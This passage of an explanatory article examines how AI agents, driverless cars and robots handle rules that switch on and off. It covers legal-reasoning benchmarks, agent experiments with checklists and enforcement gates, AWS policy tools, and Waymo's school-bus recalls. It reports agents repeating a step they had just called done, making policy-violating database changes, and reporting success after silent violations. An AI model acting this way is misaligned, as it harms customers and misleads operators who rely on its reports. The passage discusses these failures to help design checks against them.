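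| Immigration appeals | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing, yes or no | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) |

The first two rows give the percentage of correct answers. The others give macro-F1, which averages how well a model handles the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. Random guessing scores at most about 50 on this measure. The hard sets contain only 28 to 80 cases each, so most of these scores could be off by 10 to 20 points. All eight models date from 2025, and their makers have released stronger ones since.

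Translation into Prolog helped most with baggage fees, where the rules are a fee schedule and the answer is a sum. But without worked examples, o3's score on that task fell from 90.8 to 18.5 and GPT-5.2's from 77.9 to 2.5. On the yes-or-no tax questions and the immigration appeals, the best score from answering directly was higher than the best score from Prolog programs.

The errors also varied by area. Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, the most common error was to pick the right rule but encode the wrong facts, such as a person's filing status. Prolog can't correct either mistake, because it only derives what follows from the rules and facts it receives. It does expose some failures, because a program that won't run gives no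 answer, whereas a wrong direct answer usually comes without warning.

Sergot and colleagues encoded the British Nationality Act once, and anyone could then check their rules against the text. In DeonticBench the model writes new rules for every case, so a lawyer can read them afterwards but can't approve them in advance.

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tests much smaller reasoning steps. In each problem, the model must decide whether one short sentence about duties follows from another, or from two others. The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models and Phi-4, all of which are now old. GPT-4o got 84% of the single-premise problems right without examples, and 97% when given one solved example of each pattern.

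Most of the models did poorly on the step from "obligatory" to "permitted", although they accepted the equivalent step from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". The wording of the problems makes this less alarming. In one problem, the premise is "You must take care of your health" and the conclusion is "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected the step because "can choose to" suggests that doing so is optional, and many people would reject it too. Ozeki and colleagues also attribute much of the inconsistency to wording.

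Two other weaknesses matter more for rules that switch on and off. The first is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. If first-year students must submit assignments and Mia is not a first-year student, it does not follow that she is exempt, because another rule may require her to submit them. GPT-4o did worse on this pattern than on patterns without negation. An agent that makes this mistake assumes that when one rule stops applying, no other rule requires the same action. When a school bus's lights go off, for example, a driver may still have to stop for a red traffic light.

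The second weakness is that common sense interferes. Without examples, GPT-4o got 94% of the single-premise problems right when the sentences fit common sense, but 72% when they contradicted it. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern. Company policies are often arbitrary, so an agent can't assume they will match its expectations.

Neither benchmark changes the situation partway through. The facts are all on the page, and the model answers one question about them.

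### The trap turn

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested agents in conversations where the situation changes. The agent manages a project, such as a purchase that involves sending out a request for quotes and choosing a vendor. Over 44 turns, the user asks for steps out of order and cancels one step midway. The agent must perform a step only when the user asks for it and its prerequisites are complete, and must not repeat it unless the user explicitly orders a redo.

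A small formal model, the *task-state machine*, determines the right action at each turn. It contains the steps, their prerequisites, any redo the user has authorized for the current request, and a status for each step:

- To do: the agent must perform the step when asked.
- Blocked: a prerequisite is missing, so the agent must not perform the step yet.
- Done: the agent must not repeat the step without an authorized redo.
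- Cancelled: the agent must decline.

Recorded events determine these statuses, as they do the labels for the life cycle of a duty. A step becomes "done" only when there is a receipt, a line that combines the step's code with the current work order number. If the agent only writes that it has finished, the status does not change.

In one conversation, the agent obtains an insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user mentions the insurance again, with a new work order number but no instruction to redo it. The agent should reply that the step is already done. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, booked the step a second time, even when it had an accurate checklist. It wrote that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" and then booked it anyway.

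Zhang and colleagues call this the fresh-order hazard. The agent treats a new request for a finished step as a new order. It checks that the prerequisites are complete but does not check whether anyone still needs the step. In terms of norms, it checks part of the activation condition and ignores the event that ended the duty.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

Zhang and colleagues kept the model, the rules and the conversations the same and varied only how strongly the task state reached the agent:

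- Transcript: the model sees the instructions and the conversation so far.
- Checklist: software adds an accurate list of every step's status at each turn.
- Directives: software works out which step the user means and adds one line telling the model what to do, for example that the step is already done.
- Enforcement: software adds the same line and also refuses any booking that the task state forbids.

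They measured *strict success*, the share of conversations in which the agent made no mistake at all. For projects with ten steps and 128 conversations per cell, the results were:

| How the state reaches the agent | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
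| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Strict success is a harsh measure. If errors were equally likely at every turn, an agent that handled 98% of turns correctly would get through only about 41% of 44-turn conversations without error, close to the 0.38 in the first row, though the errors actually cluster at the traps. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a speech in which Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, made the same point about long tasks. He said that an agent with an error rate of 0.1% per step completes 1,000 steps without error about 35% of the time (the exact figure is nearer 37%). Strict success makes sense for duties, because a customer whose order the agent placed twice gains little from the 43 turns that went well.

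The checklist's small effect is the most surprising result. An accurate checklist raised the larger model's score by 17 points and the smaller model's by 7, and the smaller model's gain was not statistically significant. An agent that kept its own unverified status list scored 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the accurate checklist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing down the state constrains the model's behavior more strongly than reading it.

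Letting the model reason before each reply raised Qwen3-235B from 0.38 to 0.80 with the transcript alone, and directives and enforcement no longer differed significantly. A stronger model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, made no mistakes in 32 conversations when it could reason and the instructions stated that each step happens once. Without that sentence, it succeeded in 16 of 32. A clearly written norm may therefore be enough for a capable model that reasons in a task like this one, though the sample is small and the instructions must state that each step happens only once.

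The advantage of enforcement over directives also depends partly on the scoring method. If an agent refused to repeat a step but quoted the step's code and the new work order number, the main method counted the quotation as a booking. Under an alternative method that ignored such quotations, the gap between enforcement and directives was no longer significant for Qwen3-235B.

### What a gate can't do

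The software in the enforcement condition is a *gate*, a check between the agent and its tools that allows or blocks actions. Shields do a similar job in reinforcement learning, though some also check several steps ahead.

Like SocialBot's guards, a gate can stop an agent from acting but can't make it act. Across ten sets of runs with Qwen3-235B, Zhang and colleagues counted 68 cases in which the agent failed to perform a required step. The agent declined to act in 17 cases and used a wrong code or work order number in another 16. The gate caused the other 35 because its record wrongly listed a prerequisite as missing.

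Those errors arose when the model turned the instructions into a formal record. This translation was at least 99.5% accurate for the original prerequisites, codes and cancellations, but only 81% to 98% accurate for the new prerequisites that took effect after a cancellation.

Zhang and colleagues corrupted the record to measure how much it matters. Strict success fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with about one corruption per conversation, to 0.41 with about two, and to 0.06 with six or seven.

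The gate also needs a *matcher*, a call to the language model that decides which step the user means. When another model reworded all the requests, the matcher's accuracy fell from 100% to just under 98%, or about one misread request per conversation. Success dropped from 1.00 to 0.78 under enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 under directives. An obedient agent will skip a step that is still due if it is told the step is "already done". The transcript and checklist scores did not change significantly, since neither relies on the matcher.

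### When enforcement helps and when it hurts

Zhang and colleagues then tried the gate on two existing tests. In the airline part of τ²-bench, an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy and can change bookings in a database. A gate built from the policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 0.39 to 0.54 and cut the share of conversations with a wrongful database change from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrongful changes broke a rule that the gate encoded. Showing the agent the relevant state without blocking any actions raised success to 0.52, so blocking accounts for little of the gain in completed tasks. The gate made no difference for the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted forbidden changes.

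The second test, PM-Bench, measures whether a model remembers to do something when a cue appears in ordinary text. The larger model did best when software showed it the record (0.77) and worse with either gate (0.70 to 0.72). The smaller model scored 0.63 with the transcript alone and 0.72 with the checklist, but 0.55 when a gate enforced the matcher's output on which actions were due. That gate blocked about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

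The airline's database records whether a passenger has already flown, so a gate that reads the record is right whenever the database is. PM-Bench instead requires interpreting whether a remark in a conversation is the cue for a promised action. If a gate enforces that interpretation, each misreading becomes a refusal, and the agent can't overrule it even when it has read the remark correctly. With a checklist, the same agent can ignore a wrong checklist entry. Being able to ignore entries is useful on PM-Bench but harmful at the trap turn.

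The bus rule has both kinds of condition. The car's log can show whether it has stopped, but a person or a system has to judge whether the bus driver's raised hand is a signal to proceed.

These experiments use scripted, cooperative users and rules about doing things once and in order. They leave out permissions that expire and norms that conflict, so they don't test how agents handle an airline's refund deadline or a police officer who overrules a bus driver.

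### Violations that nobody sees

Many tools accept any properly formed request. The airline's cancellation tool in τ²-bench checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids it. The tool reports no error, and the agent tells the customer that everything went well.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that 78% of failures on the airline tasks with GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive older model, were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong and no tool had raised an error. An operator can't fix such failures by rerunning the agent, because nothing shows which runs went wrong.

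Their remedy is a set of four gates, which are short programs that read the requested change and the current database before the change happens. None of them calls a language model. If a gate refuses, the agent gets the reason and can try something else. Reddy and colleagues compared the refusals with the benchmark's reference solutions to see how many were correct:

| Gate | What it blocks | Refusals checked | Correct |
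|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations ruled out by fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken | 161 | 161 |
| Read first | Changes to a record the agent hasn't read in this session | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | Baggage changes that are mispriced or against policy | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

The passenger rule is a constant ban. The cancellation rule depends on the booking and the time, and the "read first" rule depends on what the agent has done so far, so both switch on and off.

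The gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second experiment with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. Consistency improved more, with the agent's chance of succeeding at a task on all five attempts rising from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks where a gate blocked something.

Reddy and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to the cancellation gate. The gate's perfect record supports this claim, but another of their tests supports it only weakly. When they removed the gate from a larger set of five, success fell by only 2 points, far less than the overall gain of 12. Removing any one of the other four raised success, even though one of them, the passenger gate, made only correct refusals. This may be because a correct refusal doesn't tell the agent how to finish the task. On one task, the agent kept running into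 the same refusal and failed all five times.

Gates are most useful against customers who lie. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The language model may accept the customer's claim, but the gate checks only the database. A better-written prompt wouldn't help here, because the model already has the rule and is applying it to false information.

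A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result comes from a single experiment with five runs per task, so the true gain could be close to zero. The gates blocked something in 43 of the model's 250 runs. Reddy and colleagues take this as proof that the model still attempts forbidden changes, but some of these blocks may have been false alarms, like those of the baggage gate.

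Gates add nothing where the tools already enforce the policy. In τ²-bench's retail section, a forbidden cancellation produces an error, and success was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them. The difference could be chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a mistake in one gate, which blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted.

The evidence that gates raise success therefore comes from one set of airline tasks. Reddy and colleagues also wrote the gates and tested them on those same tasks, and they didn't check whether stating the four rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. That comparison seems worth making, because Zhang and colleagues found on the same benchmark that showing the state did almost as well as blocking.

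### AWS Greenlight

Companies can now buy such gates. In March 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released a product with a gateway that allows or denies each request an agent makes to its tools. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), staff can write the rules in plain language, and the software converts them into Cedar, a formal policy language.

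HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists the four parts of a Cedar rule: who is asking, what action they want to take, what they want to act on, and optional conditions about the request. A refund rule could permit the customer-service agent to issue a refund on a booking if the departure time is still in the future. The gateway blocks everything by default, as AWS explains on its security blog, so if a programmer forgets to write a rule permitting an action, the agent can't take it.

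If the agent fills in the departure time itself, the gateway checks only what the agent reports, so a customer who misleads the agent can also get past the check. Reddy and colleagues' gates avoid this by reading the database. AgentCore users can add their own code that runs before each tool call, and that code could look up the booking.

In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, which adds a stage before the rules take effect. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the process:

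1. A team chooses source material, such as procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls.
2. A language model drafts formal policies from it.
3. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to determine what follows from a set of rules, flags rules that conflict and routes by which the agent could reach something it shouldn't.
4. The team sees which recorded calls the new policy would have blocked.
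5. If the team approves, Greenlight sends the policy to the gateway or to a *sandbox*, a closed environment in which the agent runs. The agent can't edit the policy in either place.

Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that the third step can also find permissions that are harmless separately but risky together. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could send those records to a stranger.

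Greenlight's rules can depend on what has already happened in the task, according to Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026). This is the feature that matters most for norms that switch on and off. A bank could permit a transfer only after an identity check has succeeded in the same task, so the check is the transition that switches the permission on. Dickson adds that the software examines every order in which an agent could call its tools, looking for one that breaks a rule. A model checker does the same for a formula of temporal logic.

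The proof has limits, and Dickson credits AWS with documenting them openly. The analysis assumes that each tool accurately reports what it did. If the identity check returns "verified" for an impostor, the transfer goes through and the proof remains valid. Greenlight can't determine who is a manager unless a rule or a request includes that information, and a rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another. Some questions also end without a verdict, which is unsurprising because checking full compliance is coNP-complete once rules contain formulas.

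Translation from prose is still the weak step. AWS describes it in more detail for an older product, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a model's answers instead of its actions. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* explains that the software turns a document into logical rules and a list of typed variables. The yes-or-no variables are atoms in the sense used here, and somebody still has to determine their values in each case. In June 2026 AWS added tools for improving such policies using tests that customers write. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy. Dickson similarly says of Greenlight that mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one.

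Greenlight was still in preview at its launch, and companies such as Delta Air Lines were only planning to use it. So far people have judged it by its design, and there are no measurements of its effect on agents comparable to those from the airline experiments. The design suits some norms better than others. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, contrasts a cap on refunds, which a finance department can set as a number, with an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers, which a person has to interpret. Bellamkonda also asks what happens when an agent tries something that no rule covers. Blocking it by default is safe for a money transfer, but it would also stop a refund that the airline owes but nobody remembered to permit.

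## What goes wrong when it is unclear whether the situation has changed?

All of these methods take the values of the atoms as given. Those values are hardest to get right near a transition, but the program still needs a value for *signal* or *released* before it can derive a duty.

### Five kinds of unclear transition

| What is unclear | Case | What a formal rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is uncertain | A truck hides the bus's lights | The answer for whatever value the program fills in, often "false" |
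| The condition is vague | A bus waits with its lights on for a child who may not come | A firm yes or no, depending on where the programmer drew the line |
| Signals conflict | The traffic light is green and a police officer holds up a hand | The stronger rule's answer or, without a ranking, neither duty |
| The change is noticed late | The lights come on, and the software registers them a second later | The right answer for a second ago |
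| The rule switches during an action | The lights come on when the car is already beside the bus | A duty that the car can no longer meet |

When a fact is uncertain, the designers choose what the program fills in. Standard defeasible logic treats a missing fact as false, so a hidden signal creates no duty to stop. The car can instead wait for a person to supply the value. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, says in a filing with California's utilities commission that its cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. This works well for a single car, but a blackout can lead many cars to request confirmation at once. During a blackout on December 20, 2025, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests began to far exceed their usual number and the workers took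 longer to respond.

A vague condition is a case of Hart's open texture, which a better camera can't resolve. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Waymo, its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined the behavior under investigation as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload passengers, is doing so, is concluding the process, or has its stop arm extended. A camera can show whether the arm is extended, but someone has to decide when preparation begins and when loading has concluded. A program will then give an equally firm answer on either side of those lines.

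Conflicting signals can involve two norms or two pieces of evidence. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet, because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals. If an officer's hand signal contradicts a green light, the programmer can rank the officer's order above the light. This ranking doesn't help when the evidence is in doubt. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With*, asks what the car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, or if that person isn't a police officer. In those cases a condition of the stronger rule is itself disputed, and the result depends partly on whether the logic blocks or propagates ambiguity.

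Detecting a change late matters more when a duty begins than when it ends. A car moving at 35 miles per hour covers about 51 feet in one second, so if its software detects the bus's lights a second late, the car may no longer be able to stop before the bus. Detecting a second late that the lights have gone off only delays the passenger by a second.

When a rule switches during an action, the program may have every fact right and still return a useless result. A car already beside the bus can't stop before reaching it, so a rule that requires this produces a violation that nobody could have avoided. Amber lights on some buses make this less common by warning drivers before they have to stop. A city that revokes a permit while a robot is inside the building site may give no such warning.

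### The school bus recall

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arm was out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the agency's investigation on October 17, the car first stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA wrote that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had very likely happened before.

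The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 incidents by late November. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*) to ask whether it would stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company considered its recent software changes sufficient and announced a voluntary recall.

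Waymo described the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which it submitted to NHTSA on December 10, 2025. Its software is designed to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. When a car was stopping or had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the school bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

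In the notation of defeasible deontic logic, the conflict looks like this:

- s1: *signal*, *stopped* ⇒ O(*stay*)
- p1: *impeding* ⇒ O(not *stay*)
- before the fix: p1 > s1
- after the fix: s1 > p1

(This is a translation. Waymo's report describes how the cars behaved and does not say that the software contains explicit rules.)

The features for avoiding priority vehicles had been in the software for some time without causing this behavior. It appeared only after a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified its own car as impeding a priority vehicle while the car waited for a school bus. In terms of the rules above, the ranking was already wrong, but it had no effect until *impeding* was evaluated as true at a school bus stop. Testers who only watched the cars drive could therefore have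 missed the error for years.

The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of the way over staying stopped for a signalling bus. Waymo installed it between November 5 and November 17, and the recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations related to the behavior, all between September 25 and November 14, and of no collisions. Axios reports that the Austin district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Because the installation took almost two weeks, we can't tell from that count alone which version those cars were running.

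### "No"

The clearest case came after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate, gives a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The events then ran as follows:

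1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane next to it.
3. The Waymo car contacted a remote worker with the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus.
5. The worker, who was in Novi, Michigan, replied "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

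Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed. The weather was clear and it was daylight.

By the NTSB's account, every atom of the bus rule had a clear value. *Signal* and *stopped* were true. *Released* was false, since the bus was still standing with its signal on and the NTSB mentions no wave from its driver. *Divided* was also false, because the street has a left-turn lane but no divider. The rule therefore required the car to stay where it was.

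The prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" would be the right answer for a school bus with its lights off, and also for a delivery van. Two separate prompts would have shown which part the worker rejected. The answer was also enough to end the duty. The December recall had moved rule s1 to the top of the ranking, but that correction doesn't help if a program wrongly sets *signal* to false, because s1 then no longer applies.

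The car had stopped before it contacted anyone, so its software already had a reason to stop. The worker's reply conflicted with that reason, or at least did not confirm it. In a letter of December 3, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote workers and the criteria by which they or the software decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. According to Axios, Waymo's response was due on January 20, eight days after the incident.

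### The recall query of November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query examines whether a recall solved the problem it addressed. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

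| Matter | Established | Still under investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | By Waymo's own account, its cars could set off too early because not impeding other vehicles took priority | Whether all the reported incidents had this cause |
| January 12, 2026 | A remote worker answered "No", and the car passed a bus with its stop arms out | Why the worker gave that answer, and the probable cause of the incident |
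| After November 17, 2025 | Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after this date | Whether the fix was adequate, and what caused the later incidents |

The finding that most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix is weaker than it seems. The defective software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the agency's first investigation stayed open for almost a year after the fix. Incidents per month could therefore have fallen sharply even though most came later. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA marked the total count as confidential. A fair comparison would also need the number of stopped school buses the cars met in each period, which NHTSA requested from Waymo in December 2025.

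Waymo told reporters in November 2026 that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. In a January statement reported by Education Week (2026), its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the Austin incidents had involved no collisions and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. The January 12 incident gives some support to the comparison, since five other vehicles passed the same bus.

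Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and estimates that Waymo's record of school bus violations is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He and Peña may be measuring different things, since Peña refers to safety performance rather than traffic violations. Koopman also points out that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry cameras that record violations, while reports from Atlanta depend on chance witnesses. The absence of citations since March is therefore better evidence about Austin than about cities without such cameras. Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

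Waymo has also worked on recognizing the signals. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a company statement about collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions" with the Austin school district. The recall report had located the defect in the software's priorities, so the statement suggests that Waymo saw reason to look at grounding as well.

In all of these cases where the sequence is known, the car slowed or stopped at first. The cars in Atlanta and on East Oltorf Street both did, and the recall over police hand signals concerns cars that fail to *stay* stopped. The software mostly detected that a duty had begun but misjudged whether it had ended.

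### A robot arm and a changing sign

Investigators have to reconstruct what a car's software registered, and why, after the event. In a simulation, researchers know the true value of every atomic proposition at every step, so they can measure how often a wrong value leads to a violation. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) measured this for a robot arm governed by defeasible deontic logic in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*.

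The simulated arm pushes a 9-centimeter cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 centimeters wide. Every run starts with the cube in one of the eight outer cells, and the goal is in the cell directly opposite, so the shortest route leads through the center. A colored sign determines whether the cube may go there:

- The center cell is forbidden unless the sign is green.
- When the sign is yellow, the arm must first bring the cube to one of two yellow check-in cells.
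- When the cube arrives, the sign turns green if the cube has stayed out of the center, and red if it has been there.
- A red sign creates a duty to enter the center, which clashes with the ban. A further rule responds to this deadlock by forbidding the cube to move.
- If the cube is in the center illegally, the arm must push it out. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, written with the compensation operator ⊗.

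Before each push, the system goes through four steps:

1. A *world model*, a neural network trained to predict the effects of actions, estimates from the camera image what a possible push would do.
2. Small trained components called probes convert the prediction into facts that the rules can use, such as the cube's position.
3. A logic program derives the duties in force, and the planner checks possible plans of up to three pushes against them.
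4. The arm carries out the first push of the chosen plan, and the cycle starts again.

The system therefore applies the rules to the cube's predicted position. This lets it reject a forbidden push before the arm makes it, but if the prediction is wrong, the system applies the rules to the wrong position.

Waldner and colleagues compared three agents over 400 runs each, with 50 variations of each of the eight tasks. The "realistic" agent ignores the rules. The "deviant" agent counts each violation as a loss of half a cell's width of progress. The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts will break a rule.

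| Agent | Runs that reached the goal | Entered the center when forbidden | Entered the center when permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 72.7% | 35.6% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 20.4% | 45.0% |
| Social | 66.2% | 7.4% | 53.5% |

The last two columns give the share of decisions at which the cube was outside the center and then moved in. The social agent responded to the sign as intended, entering the center about seven times as often when it was permitted. The realistic agent entered more often when the center was forbidden, so the layout of the task can't explain the social agent's behavior.

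In 64.7% of the social agent's runs, no part of the cube entered the center illegally, 5.9 times the realistic agent's share. The social agent's success rate was low because it usually also failed the task when it committed a violation. Once the sign had turned red, the agent obeyed the rule against moving and never reached the goal.

### What perception errors did

To find out how many violations came from perception, Waldner and colleagues reran the social agent with true positions from the simulator instead of predictions. This "oracle" version followed the rules in 93% of runs, 28.3 percentage points more than the version that used predictions. The rules, planner and tasks were the same, so the difference came from wrong atoms. They call the mismatch between the world and the atoms that are supposed to describe it the *grounding isomorphism gap*.

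Half of the predictions were within 1.9 centimeters of where the cube ended up, and the average error was 3.1 centimeters. But one in ten was off by at least 6.7 centimeters (half a cell), and one in a hundred by at least 19 centimeters (more than a cell). A few centimeters are enough to make a push along the edge of the center cell illegal.

The opposite error also occurred. The duty to push the cube out of the center arose 129 times for the social agent, but in 68 of those cases the cube wasn't there, and the agent gave up its route to make up for something it hadn't done. For the deviant agent, 57 of 141 such duties were false alarms. A score that counts only violations would not reflect these detours, because an agent that leaves a cell it never entered breaks no rule.

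When Waldner and colleagues had the social agent treat the cube as larger than it is, with a safety margin of 4 centimeters, the share of runs without a violation rose from 64.7% to 88.7%. The success rate also rose, because fewer runs ended with a red sign. This margin is too small to cover the rare errors of 19 centimeters, and the researchers leave the choice of the best margin to later work.

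The logic took 16.6 milliseconds to reach each verdict, while the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push. On a physical arm, a sign that changed during that time could make the verdicts out of date before the arm moved, so a slow planner can make the robot notice a change late even if the camera is fast.

### Four readings of one ban

"The center cell is off-limits" seems about as clear as a rule can be. To enforce it, however, a programmer has to decide which part of the cube must stay out and when to check. Waldner and colleagues took the social agent's recorded runs and scored them again under four readings:

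| What must stay out of the center | Checked along the whole path | Checked only when the cube is at rest |
|---|---|---|
| The cube's midpoint | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Every part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

(The figure of 65.5% differs slightly from 64.7% because this scoring covers only the ban on the center.)

The same runs look almost perfect under one reading and poor under another, a difference of 32.3 percentage points. For the other two agents, the largest differences were 23.9 and 23.2 points. Waldner and colleagues use the term *ontological isomorphism gap* to describe how one legal conclusion can become several different constraints on movement, all faithful to the text. They observe that a legislator drafting the rule would never see how many readings there are, because the readings became apparent only when the researchers built the environment and tried to enforce the ban in it.

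The result concerns only scoring. Nobody has measured how well an agent would have done if it had planned under the looser reading, which would have led it to choose different pushes. But scoring matters too, as the Waymo investigation shows. NHTSA's definition of the behavior under investigation includes passing a bus that is only preparing to load, while under Texas law the duty to stop doesn't begin until the bus is standing. An engineer using NHTSA's definition could therefore count more incidents than a Texas court would from the same videos.

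### A license revoked mid-run

In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues changed the rules during the run. At the third time step, they added a rule that a white sign obliges the arm to return the cube to its starting cell, and they turned the sign white. Any permission that came from a green sign ended at that moment.

In 152 of the 400 runs, the cube was in the center when this happened. In 112 of those, it was there legally because the arm had brought it to the check-in cell, the sign had turned green, and the cube had entered with a valid license. The white sign then revoked that license. In the other 40, the cube was already breaking the rules or entered the center at that step.

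The logic treats all 152 cases alike. Because the ban on the center is in force and the cube is in the center, the arm has violated a duty and must push the cube out. The arm had done this by the next time step in 114 of the 152 runs (75%). The cube eventually returned to its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs. The contrary-to-duty obligation worked well as a repair, since the agent neither froze nor derived contradictory duties.

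Even so, the verdict on those 112 runs seems unfair, because no agent could have removed the cube in the instant between the old rule and the new one. Legislators often avoid this result by giving people time to comply. A programmer could similarly write that when a license ends, the arm has two steps to push the cube out, and that the cube violates the rule only if it is still there afterwards. Defeasible deontic logic, once extended to include time, can express this as an achievement obligation with a deadline. The rule as written had no such clause, so the program could not distinguish a cube that had entered without permission from one whose permission had just ended.

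### Logic, grounding or wording?

One way to tell these failures apart, based on the oracle agent, is to give a system the true value of every atom. If it still does the wrong thing, the problem is in its rules or their ranking, and if it now does the right thing, the problem was in the grounding. If people who know all the facts still can't agree on what the system should do, the wording needs attention.

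By this test, the defect behind Waymo's December recall was largely one of logic. A car that had correctly detected the bus's signals would still have set off whenever it also determined that it was in the way. The incident on East Oltorf Street looks like a failure of grounding, because a true answer to the prompt would have given the car a reason to stay, although the NTSB has yet to determine the cause. The 68 false alarms in the robot study were certainly failures of grounding. Late notice is also a failure of grounding, because the atom's value is correct but for the wrong moment. Conflicting signals are a problem of logic when two norms conflict, and of grounding when two sensors or witnesses disagree.

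A rule's wording is at fault when nobody has decided how long a bus may wait for a late child, or which part of a cube has to stay out of a cell. It is also at fault in the 112 runs with a revoked license, where the program had the facts right and applied the rule correctly, but the rule didn't provide for anyone in the middle of a lawful act.

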